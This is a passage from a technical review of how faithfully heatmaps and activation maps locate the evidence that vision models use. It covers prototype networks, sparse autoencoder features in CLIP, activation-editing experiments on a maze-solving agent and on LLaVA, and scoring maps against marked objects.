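Removing only the pixels outside the highlighted region would not distinguish the first activation from the third, and removing only the pixels inside it would not distinguish the first from the second.

### Networks that compare image parts

Many of these tests use prototype networks, the "this looks like that" classifiers, because their explanations are specific claims about one part of the photograph.

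ProtoPNet, the 2019 model on which most later ones build, first turns the photograph into a grid of vectors with ordinary convolutional layers. It also stores a set of vectors called prototypes, typically ten per class. During training, it replaces each prototype with the most similar grid vector from a training photograph, so that people can see an example of what the prototype stands for. For a new photograph, it compares each prototype $p$ with every grid vector $z_j$ and keeps the highest similarity:

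$$g_p=\max_j\ \log\frac{d_j+1}{d_j+\varepsilon},\qquad d_j=\lVert z_j-p\rVert^2$$

Here $d_j$ is the squared distance between the two vectors, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A final layer combines these similarities into class scores. To show which part matched, the software upsamples the grid of similarities and draws a box around the highest 5 or 10 percent of the values.

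Carmichael and colleagues calculated how much of the image each grid vector can depend on in such networks. In most of them, the mean receptive field was 100 percent of the image, so every vector could depend on every pixel, while the box was based on only about 5 percent. The smallest mean was about 70 percent, in a version built on VGG-19. These are theoretical receptive fields, so they don't measure how strongly the pixels outside the box affect the match.

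### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this influence. They defined spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarities that anyone could cause without touching the highlighted region:

$$\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\ \lVert s_p(x)-s_p(\bar x)\rVert$$

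In this formula, $s_p(x)$ is the grid of similarities between prototype $p$ and photograph $x$, and $\bar x$ can be any image that matches $x$ inside the highlighted region. If $\Delta$ is zero, nothing outside the region matters.

No one can test every image, so Sacha and colleagues searched for one that would lower a prototype's activation. They took the prototype with the highest activation in a photograph and drew a box around the top 10 percent of its upsampled similarities. They calculated how each pixel affected that activation and changed the pixels outside the box to lower it. They repeated this for 40 steps, changing each value by at most 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the total limit is 40 percent of the full range.

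A large drop proves that the activation depends on pixels outside the box. A small drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a longer search or larger changes might have produced a larger drop.

They used three measures to compare the original and altered photographs:

- **Location change** is one minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
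- **Activation change** is the percentage by which the prototype's highest activation falls.
- **Rank change** is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that are more active than the chosen one.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to reduce misalignment with two training techniques. One passes each photograph through the network twice, masking everything outside the highlighted region on the second pass, and penalizes differences between the two similarity grids. The other fills one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs.

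They tested four prototype networks built on ResNet-34, using CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. In the table, each arrow leads from the original network to the best version trained with one or both techniques:

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy lost to the altered pixels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 8.2 → 2.5 |
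| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 5.8 → 1.9 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 4.9 |

All four original networks depended on pixels outside the box, but the average box did not move far. ProtoPNet's average location change of 24 percent would equal a sideways shift of about 14 percent of the box's width if every box moved that way and kept its size. It could also come from about a quarter of the boxes moving away completely while the rest did not move.

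Activation change is hard to compare between networks because they calculate similarity differently. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and a grid vector moves from a squared distance of 0 to 0.01. ProtoPNet's similarity falls by half, from 9.2 to 4.6. ProtoTree uses $e^{-d}$, which falls only from 1 to 0.99. A small activation change therefore does not mean ProtoTree is robust, and it lost more accuracy than any other network in the test. TesNet compares vectors by projecting one onto the other. Sacha and colleagues think this explains most of its robustness, since removing its special training terms made little difference.

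The test also doesn't distinguish a displaced field from a wide one that is centred on the box. A square covering ten percent of a 224-pixel image is about 71 pixels wide. In the gradient measurements on an ordinary ResNet-34, influence at the centre of the last grid had a standard deviation of about 96 pixels. If that applied here, a centred box of this size would be much too small, containing only about 15 percent of the influence inside the image. ProtoPNet did better when built on VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, with an activation change of 7.0 percent and a rank change of 1.2.

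### How far the training remedy helped

The remedy worked well for ProtoPNet but hardly at all for ProtoPool, which Sacha and colleagues suggest may be due to ProtoPool's own similarity function. Accuracy on unaltered photographs barely changed, going from 76.4 to 76.5 percent for ProtoPNet and from 82.5 to 82.9 percent for ProtoTree. The second pass made training about 40 percent longer on average.

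By itself, hiding random rectangles reduced ProtoPNet's activation change on birds from 23.7 to 5.0 percent and raised accuracy to 78.6 percent. On cars, it reduced the activation change only from 28.4 to 28.3 percent, but combining it with the penalty reduced the change to 1.3 percent.

The remedy does not change the architecture, so the theoretical receptive field is as wide as before. Sacha and colleagues also measured the improvement with the same 40-step search, and a stronger search might still find that pixels outside the box matter.

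### PixPNet: drawing the whole receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues proposed PixPNet, a prototype network with a guarantee. It differs from ProtoPNet mainly in how it draws heatmaps and the size of its receptive fields.

An algorithm called FunctionalRF works through the network's operations and records exactly which pixels each grid position can depend on, its receptive field. To draw a heatmap, PixPNet starts with all zeros and copies each position's similarity to every pixel in its field. Where fields overlap, it keeps the highest value. The bright area for the best match therefore contains every pixel that could have affected it, even if an operation in the network had transposed the grid.

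With a field of 100 percent, this method would colour the whole image. Carmichael and colleagues therefore cut standard networks off at an earlier layer, where the fields are smaller, and looked for versions that still classified well. These are their results on uncropped bird photographs:

| Network and where they cut it | Mean receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 72.9% |
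| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 81.8% |

Accuracy was 6.5 points lower with a field of 9.7 percent of the image, about the area of a 70-pixel square, than with the full image. The size of the field explains only part of this difference, because the networks also differ in depth and design. A ResNet-18 cut to a field of 15.4 percent reached 57.2 percent accuracy, far below the VGG-16 with a field of almost the same size.

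The original ProtoPNet reached 80.2 percent accuracy, but on photographs cropped to the bird, which makes the task easier. Carmichael and colleagues also found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used accuracy on the test images to guide training, so the reported figures may be too high.

"Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks" compares PixPNet's heatmaps with upsampled ones by adding an image's pixels back to random noise, starting with those each map ranked highest. With the smaller VGG-13 receptive field, the prototype's similarity returned to its original value after 13.0 percent of the pixels were added in PixPNet's order, compared with 84.1 percent in the upsampled map's order. The test favors PixPNet because its method ranks the entire receptive field of the best match first, and the similarity must return once all those pixels are back. The result confirms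 that PixPNet finds the right field but doesn't show which pixels within it mattered.

### Blacking out the highlighted pixels

If the highlighted pixels drive the match between an image and a prototype, removing only them should weaken it. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) blacked out up to 2 percent of each image, following the pixel order given by each of several heatmap methods, and recorded how much of the similarity remained. They kept the area small because large black areas can make a network behave unpredictably.

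The table shows the average share of the similarity that remained for ResNet-50-based networks on bird photographs from the test set. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to trace a match back to the pixels.

| Order of deletion | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Upsampled heatmap | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.66 | 0.82 |
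| PRP | 0.61 | 0.65 |

For ProtoTree, the pixels under the upsampled heatmap mattered only slightly more than random pixels, while the pixels PRP found mattered much more. The gap between the two methods was smaller for ProtoPNet, possibly because its photographs were cropped. The bird fills more of a cropped image, so a misplaced box is more likely to land on something relevant.

The misplacement also made more of ProtoTree's prototypes appear to lie on the background, overlapping the bird by less than 5 percent of their area. This was true of 35.4 percent of prototypes with upsampling but only 0.5 percent with PRP, so almost all of the apparent background bias came from the upsampling.

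When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletion to 10 percent of the image, ProtoPNet's prototypes lost 80 percent of their similarity before 2 percent of the pixels had been deleted. ProtoTree's prototypes lost that much after about 7 percent. A small area can therefore account for most of the similarity, although in theory every pixel can influence it.

ProtoPNet's figure probably understates that area. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured it on the training photographs that supplied the prototypes. On those photographs, the distance to the prototype starts at zero, where ProtoPNet's similarity falls most steeply as distance grows. Even random deletion lowered the similarity more on those photographs, to 0.77, than on the test photographs.

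### Tracing sparse autoencoder features to their pixels

Sparse autoencoders create the same problem in transformers, because people name their features after the patches where they are strongest. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe the standard design:

$$f=\max\big(0,\ W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

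Here $h$ is a patch token from the transformer, $f$ is a much longer list of feature values, and $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the token. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimize

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes large feature values, so most features end up at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

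Stevens and colleagues interpret a feature by looking at the image patches where it activates most strongly. One CLIP feature activated strongly on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, so they interpreted it as a "Brazil" feature. But once attention has mixed information across tokens, a feature can activate strongly at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image.

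Han and colleagues looked for such cases in every layer of the CLIP model ViT-L/14. For each feature, they took the patch where it was strongest and used AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to attention, to divide the feature's value there among the patches of the input image. This is how they found that the "Despair" feature, strongest on a patch of floor, depended on spilled pills together with a frowning face. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in icons, where CLIP and DINO models recognized abstract concepts such as "angry" through concrete cues such as fire.

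### The insertion test

LRP can assign relevance to activations that do not affect the result, so Han and colleagues checked its output. They inserted patches of the photograph one by one into a blank image and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. They compared two insertion orders, one starting with the patches where the feature was strongest and the other with the patches that AttnLRP ranked highest.

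The AttnLRP order restored the activation much faster across the layers. It did slightly better even for features that were strongest at the patches that caused them. AttnLRP also ranked patches better than plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution from many partly hidden copies of the image.

A mostly blank canvas is unlike the training images, so a feature's activation on it may differ from its activation in a photograph. The high-norm tokens found in some transformers tend to appear over uniform patches, and nearly every patch on this canvas is uniform. The canvas affects both orders of insertion, so comparing them is more reliable than measuring how much activation either one restores.

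### How many features are displaced

In Han and colleagues' hand count, the share of displaced features peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22. Before layer 9, they found few mismatches, all in features of the classification token. Many of the mismatched features represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

Most features were therefore local, even in the worst layer. The exact share that were not local is uncertain, partly because the count was subjective. The sample was also small. With only 100 features per layer, the true share in the worst layer could be from about 9 to 22 percent due to chance alone. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative, because Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains its first features to reconstruct the tokens without help from the later ones. Those first features may therefore represent broader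 concepts.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) automated a related test. They took two crops of the same photograph, one shifted from the other by one patch horizontally and vertically, so that most patches appeared in both with identical pixels. Within the shared area, they measured the average distance each feature's activation would have to move to turn one crop's map into the other's. A feature's score was this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, averaged over the five photographs that activated the feature most.

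Most features stayed on the same content. In the final layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, 4,881 of 32,768 features (15 percent) scored above 0.20, meaning their activation moved by more than four patches on average after a one-patch shift. The shares were 29 percent in the smaller ViT-B/16 and 32 percent in a version of ViT-L/14 that uses larger images. Ro and colleagues chose a different cutoff for each model based on its score distribution, so these shares are only roughly comparable.

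The unstable features were mainly active on high-norm tokens. In ViT-L/14, their average activation was 171.6 on those tokens and 2.7 on all others. This fits the finding that high-norm tokens often hold information about the whole image.

The 15 percent is close to Han and colleagues' 14 percent, but the two tests measure different things. A feature that was always strongest three patches to the left of its cause would move with the photograph and so pass Ro and colleagues' test, but Han and colleagues would count it as displaced. Shifting the photograph also changes the position vectors added to the patches, so some features may have moved because of their position rather than their surroundings.

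### Do adversarial changes exaggerate the role of context?

Sacha and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes outside the box. Such a search can combine tiny effects from a very large number of pixels. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224-pixel colour image. A tenth of the values are inside the box and have a weight of 10 each, and the rest have a weight of 1. If every value can change by up to $\delta$, changing the inside can lower the activation by about 150,500$\delta$ and changing the outside by about 135,500$\delta$. An adversarial search could therefore lower the activation almost as much from outside the box as from inside, even though each value inside matters ten times as much.

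Random changes of the same size outside the box would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is proportional to the square root of the number of values, or about 368$\delta$ here. Real networks are not weighted sums, but adversarial changes to their inputs also work by adding up many small effects. A large drop under attack therefore shows that context can affect the match, but not that it had much influence in the original photograph.

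The attack also had a fairly moderate effect. Even after 40 steps aimed at a single prototype, ProtoPNet kept about three quarters of its activation on average, and the other three networks kept about 89 percent or more.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that JPEG compression and specially crafted noise could each disrupt the matches made by ProtoPNet, a prototype network. Compression changes pixels both inside and outside the box, so that result does not show how much the outside matters.

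The best evidence that doesn't rely on an adversarial search comes from transformers. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested classifiers that assign a score, called evidence, to each part of a bird. First, they removed every part but one and measured how much that part's evidence changed. Then they removed only that part and measured how much of its evidence remained. Finally, they processed each part's patches without the other patches and measured the classifier's accuracy, first with the original weights and then after retraining the last layers.

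The ProtoPNet in this comparison uses a transformer instead of convolutional layers. IsoPartFormer is Tomczyk and colleagues' own design, which always processes parts separately and lets two parts exchange information only in a score that it reports for that pair. The first two columns show results with the removed pixels replaced by the image's mean colour:

| Network | Evidence changed without the other parts | Evidence left without the part itself | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with separate parts | After retraining |
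|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| IsoPartFormer with full attention | 20.4% | 86.0% | 92.6% | – | – |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0% | 5.9% | 91.9% | – | – |

In the first four networks, at least 66 percent of a part's evidence remained after the part was removed. Removing the other parts hardly changed ProtoViT's evidence, which on its own would suggest a local response, but most of the evidence also remained after the part itself was removed, so both tests are necessary. Either the part or the other parts may be enough to produce the evidence, as with an activation that equals the larger of *i* and *o*. Another possible explanation is that ProtoViT gives almost any content a high score.

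Some of the remaining evidence could be a response to the replacement colour. IsoPartFormer kept 5.9 percent of a part's evidence when the colour replaced the part and 18.8 percent when blur did, although this evidence could not have come from other parts. But the version with full attention kept 86.0 percent, so attention between parts probably accounts for most of the difference between the two models.

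The drops in accuracy are harder to interpret, because a network trained on whole images has never processed a part alone. PDiscoFormer recovered to within four points of its normal accuracy after retraining, so much of its initial drop came from the unfamiliar input. ProtoPNet remained almost 29 points below its normal accuracy. Separation lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars. Its explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between a part's stated contribution and the actual effect, compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks.

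Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion without covering anything in the image. They averaged a transformer's tokens over one part of a bird and trained a linear classifier to predict features such as the colour of the beak. With DINOv3, tokens from the wing predicted features of the head almost as well as tokens from the head did. When they separated the parts before the transformer processed them, tokens from one part predicted the features of another much less well. Attention must therefore have carried information between the parts, and the result can't be explained only by certain wings and heads tending to occur together in birds.

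Adversarial search therefore does not explain these transformers' dependence on context. The evidence on convolutional prototype networks is less clear, because the attack may exaggerate the role of context and the deletion tests showed that small areas can be decisive.

Replacing pixels with other natural content would avoid both crafted noise and flat colour. Tomczyk and colleagues did this with IsoPartFormer, replacing a part in one image with the same part from an image of another class. Across their fine-grained test sets, which included bird, aircraft and car photographs, the new part's evidence pointed to the class it came from in 57 to 80 percent of cases and to the original image's class in at most 0.5 percent. The scores of the other parts hardly changed. Swapping the surroundings of a highlighted region in the same way would show how much a convolutional network's match depends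 on context that occurs in real photographs.

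## Tests that change the activation itself

Changing the pixels in a region changes every activation that depends on them, so it cannot show which of those activations affected the output. To find out, researchers leave the image unchanged and edit the activation at one position while the network runs.

### Information that later layers ignore

A probe can detect an object in an activation even if the next layer multiplies that information by zero, so that it has no effect on the output.

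*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) found a likely example in LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model that answers questions about images in words. An image encoder turns the image into 576 patch tokens, and a language model processes them together with the words of the question. Neo and colleagues decoded each patch token inside the language model into the word it most resembled. In a photograph of apples, some background tokens decoded into numbers, possibly the count of the apples. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description of the image. The numbers still appeared afterwards, so the language model had probably computed them from other tokens.

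*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same kind of gap on a larger scale, but with a weaker test. Zhang asked three vision-language models whether an object was present in a photograph. In 68 to 91 percent of the cases where a model answered wrongly, at least one middle layer had favoured the right answer. Replacing the activations in those layers with ones from another image almost never corrected the answer. But the other image was always one with the opposite right answer. Since the only options were "yes" and "no", its right answer was the wrong answer the model had already given. The replacement was therefore unlikely to correct the answer even if the model's output depended on those layers.

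Later layers use much of the information that a probe can find. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested four vision-language models on diagrams. It replaced activations with their average over the dataset at the positions where a probe worked best. All four models became less accurate at naming the colours and shapes of nodes.

### Zeroing, averaging and moving

The simplest edit sets an activation to zero. Suppose an activation $a$ is 4 over grass and 6 over a dog, and a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0, 2 - a)$. The unit outputs 0 in both cases, but setting $a$ to zero makes it output 2, a value no photograph would produce. The network's prediction may then change even if it never depended on the difference in $a$ between grass and dog.

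Replacing the activation with its average, here 5, keeps that unit inactive. But the activation may never actually take that value. Another unit, computing max(0, 1 − |*a* − 5|), outputs 0 for both grass and dog but 1 for the average.

Averaging whole vectors also affects length. Neo and colleagues replaced patch tokens with an average token to preserve their length, because image tokens are usually much longer than word tokens. But the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. If all tokens have the same length and their average cosine similarity is 0.25, the average token is half as long.

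Moving an activation tests whether its position matters, which deletion cannot do, but the move may also simply disrupt the network. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the column positions that the image encoder assigns to patches, leaving the pixels unchanged. In three models, this produced the same answer as flipping the whole image for 84 to 93 percent of left–right questions. But these questions have only two possible answers, so any disruption that changes the answer looks like a success. Randomly shuffling the column positions also changed many answers, even when the two objects stayed in the same order. Shuffles that reversed their order changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often, so position did matter, but disruption accounted for part of the effect.

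A safer method, often called activation patching, replaces the activation with one from another real image, so each inserted value is one the network produces in practice. Its combination with the rest of the image may still be new.

All of these edits can also miss an activation that the network normally uses. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) blocked the route by which some models normally pass information from the image tokens to the answer. The models switched to another route, through the words of the question, and still answered correctly. A small effect therefore shows that a model can do without an activation, but the model may still normally use it.

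### The maze-solving agent

The clearest case of a trustworthy activation map comes from a maze-solving network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. At each step, the network receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the maze and either moves one square or stays put. During training, the cheese was always within the top right 5×5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71 percent of the time.

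A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16×16 positions, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the maps and found 11 channels with positive activations at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the activations moved with it. The architecture did not guarantee this match, because in the standard version of this design, an activation at that depth has a theoretical receptive field 45 pixels wide, about two thirds of the picture's width.

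Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability that the agent would take the direct path to the chosen square, adjusted for the length of the path:

$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$. $P$ is a typical probability per step, not the share of attempts that succeed. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average $P$ of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If every step of a ten-step path had these probabilities, the agent would walk it without a mistake 1.3 percent of the time with the first edit and 2.6 percent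 with the second. It would reach the target more often, because it can turn back after a wrong step.

The value +5.5 came from trying several strengths on one maze, and real cheese may never produce it. A second experiment avoids this problem by copying the 11 channels' activations from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

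The map in channel 55 passes tests of both steps, because the activation moves when the cheese moves in the picture, and the agent goes somewhere else when the researchers move the activation. Disruption alone might make the agent wander, but would be unlikely to send it to a square the researchers had chosen. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues moved a transformer's high-norm activations to an added token without changing its classification accuracy.

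The edits did not fully control the agent, though. It ignored some targets, especially squares far from its usual route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected it better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels. A bright spot in channel 55 shows one place that attracts the agent, but it may still go to the corner.

The 11 channels affect behaviour through more than the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes. Copying the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities by 1.26 percent, and copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed them by 0.88 percent. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percent respectively.

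### Removing an object's tokens in LLaVA

Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA needs the tokens at an object's position to name the object. They chose simple photographs in which the object filled about 2 to 4 percent of the image, and kept only those in which covering the object with noise stopped the model from identifying it. They then replaced selected tokens at the language model's input with the average token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

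The table shows the percentage of correct identifications that became wrong after the replacement. The models had to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" LLaVA-Phi is a related model that uses a different language model.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | LLaVA 1.5, description | LLaVA 1.5, yes or no | LLaVA 1.5, question | LLaVA-Phi, description |
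|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 | 47.5 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 | 82.9 |
| Highest-ranked by Integrated Gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 |

Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours made the model far worse at naming the object than replacing a slightly larger number of random tokens did. It also had a larger effect than replacing the tokens that an attribution method ranked highest. Replacing the high-norm tokens, which can hold information about the whole image, hardly affected the model's ability to name a small object.

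However, when Neo and colleagues replaced only the tokens that overlapped the object, LLaVA 1.5 still named it in two thirds of its descriptions. Much of the information about the object was therefore available in the adjacent tokens, as we would expect if attention in the image encoder had spread it to nearby patches.

The figures for LLaVA 1.5 are less precise than they look. The figures for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that they come from about 40 photographs, although 4,318 passed the filters. The test also does not cover photographs in which the model recognizes an object from its surroundings, because the noise filter removed them.

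### The same test on newer models

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, repeated the test with 2,248 objects on LLaVA 1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5. They asked the models to list the objects in an image and to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. The table shows accuracy in percent. The gradient-ranked and random sets each contained 8 percent of the tokens for LLaVA and 16 percent for InternVL, about as many as the object's own tokens or slightly more.

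| Tokens changed | LLaVA 7B, naming | LLaVA 7B, box | InternVL, naming | InternVL, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| Object | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| Highest-ranked by Integrated Gradients | 44.0 | 15.8 | 71.0 | 16.2 |
| Random | 56.6 | 35.1 | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| High-norm | 59.5 | 35.1 | 83.4 | 72.6 |
| All tokens, shuffled | 62.4 | 1.9 | 81.2 | 4.7 |

The main result holds for both models, and here changing the object's tokens without their neighbours was enough to cause a large drop. In the last row, shuffling all the tokens before the language model received them barely affected naming but almost completely prevented the models from placing the box. The language model needs the content of an object's tokens to name the object, but not their positions in the grid.

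Schaumlöffel and colleagues also copied tokens from inside an object to the positions around it. The predicted box grew by about as much as the area they had filled. This test comes closest to the maze experiment, because editing a chosen position changed the output predictably.

Questions about how two objects relate gave a different result. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the tokens of one object in photographs of two. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5 to 19.6 percent, but its accuracy at stating the object's position relative to the other fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 percent. The two LLaVA models also kept most of their accuracy on relations, but the smaller one was near chance even before the replacement, with 24.8 percent correct on four-option questions.

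One explanation is that the background also contains information about where objects are. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the middle one. They replaced the left square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that had been on the right in another image, and did the reverse for the right square. This changed the information about position while keeping each colour in place. Replacing the squares' tokens alone did not reliably change the answer, but replacing them together with the strip of background around each square did. Examining only the tokens over a square would therefore miss much of the information about its position.

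Another explanation for Liu and colleagues' result is that the edit itself revealed the answer. A patch of average tokens looks unlike the background, so it could mark where the object had been. The position of the remaining object may also have helped reveal the answer.

### A conflicting result

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found almost no correlation between a token's effect on the output and its overlap with the object. They corrupted an image, restored one token at a time inside the image encoder, and measured how much of the original output returned. The correlation was 0.062 for CLIP across 100 samples, and ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 for six larger models.

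Part of the disagreement may come from how Kumar S and colleagues measure overlap. They divide the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One influential token they give as an example had an overlap of 0.049, so it could have been completely inside the box. Other influential tokens had no overlap, so the measure does not explain all of the disagreement.

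Restoring one token at a time also misses information that several tokens share. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), replacing only the last token left 90 to 98 percent of nine models' outputs unchanged, while replacing all tokens changed 60 to 84 percent. Most of that effect came from the image tokens. Neo and colleagues replaced all of an object's tokens together, so their test is better suited to objects that cover several patches.

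### When position was a good guide

Layer depth alone does not distinguish the tests that succeeded from those that failed. The maze agent's channels were halfway through the network, which fits the idea that deeper layers mix more of the image. But the tokens that Neo and colleagues replaced came from the end of a deep image encoder, and most of them still contained information about what was nearby. Han and colleagues likewise found that most sparse-autoencoder features were local even in the least local layer of a CLIP model.

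Depth matters more for whether the model still uses a token. Salazar and colleagues replaced all the image tokens in one layer of Qwen3-VL with those from an image that had a different answer. When the model was asked to name an object, the replacement changed its answer even in late layers. When it was asked where two objects were relative to each other, the replacement had no effect after the middle layers, because the model had already passed the information to the words of the question. For such questions, a heatmap of a late layer could show activations that no longer affect the answer.

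The successes mostly involved small, compact objects. The cheese fills one square of the maze, and Neo and colleagues selected objects that covered only a few percent of the photograph. The failures more often involved something spread across the image, such as the floor token that responded to spilled pills and a frowning face. Size also affects how much an edit can show. InternVL processes both a small version of the whole image and enlarged sections of it. Removing an object's tokens from the small version lowered box accuracy by 64.8 points for small objects but only 26.1 points for large ones, perhaps because the enlarged sections still contained enough of a large object for the model to locate it.

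Results differed most consistently by task. An agent that walks to a goal and a model that draws a box must both use location, and moving or copying their activations changed the output as predicted. A classifier trained on one label per image does not have to use location. CLIP's training does not require its patch tokens to stay local either, since it matches whole images with captions, but its output comes from a separate token. Raghu and colleagues found that this preserves location better than averaging the patches.

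No study varied depth, object size and training task together, so their separate effects remain uncertain. The researchers also selected favourable cases. Mini and colleagues chose 11 of 128 channels because their maps followed the cheese. Neo and colleagues kept only images in which hiding the object changed the model's answer, as did Schaumlöffel and colleagues. Their results show that a local activation can identify what a model uses, but not how often a randomly chosen activation does.

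## Tests on ordinary photographs with marked objects

Many public photographs come with a box or outline that people have drawn around the main object. Researchers can therefore measure how well heatmaps match the marked objects in hundreds of ordinary photographs, without selecting favourable cases. This takes much less work than editing activations, but it compares the heatmap with the object, not with the evidence the model used.

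### Three ways to score a map

The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel of each map. If that pixel lies inside the object's box, the map scores a hit, and a method's score is its share of hits. The energy-based version uses the whole map:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{p\in O}M(p)}{\sum_{p}M(p)}$$

Here $M(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, and $O$ is the set of pixels inside the object's outline. A uniform map gets a score equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers.

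Overlap scores compare the object with the region of the map above a threshold, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the region that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that lies in the region. Suppose a dog covers 20 grid cells and the map marks four of them, all on its head. Precision is 1, but recall and overlap are 0.2. If the model recognizes dogs by their heads, this map is correct, yet a map that marks the whole dog gets a better overlap score.

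The choice of score can change which method looks best. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) compared maps of a vision transformer on ImageNet. A method based on LRP had the highest precision (0.91) and the lowest overlap (0.20), while their own method, BiCAM, ranked last on precision (0.59) and first on overlap (0.54).

### When a correct map fails

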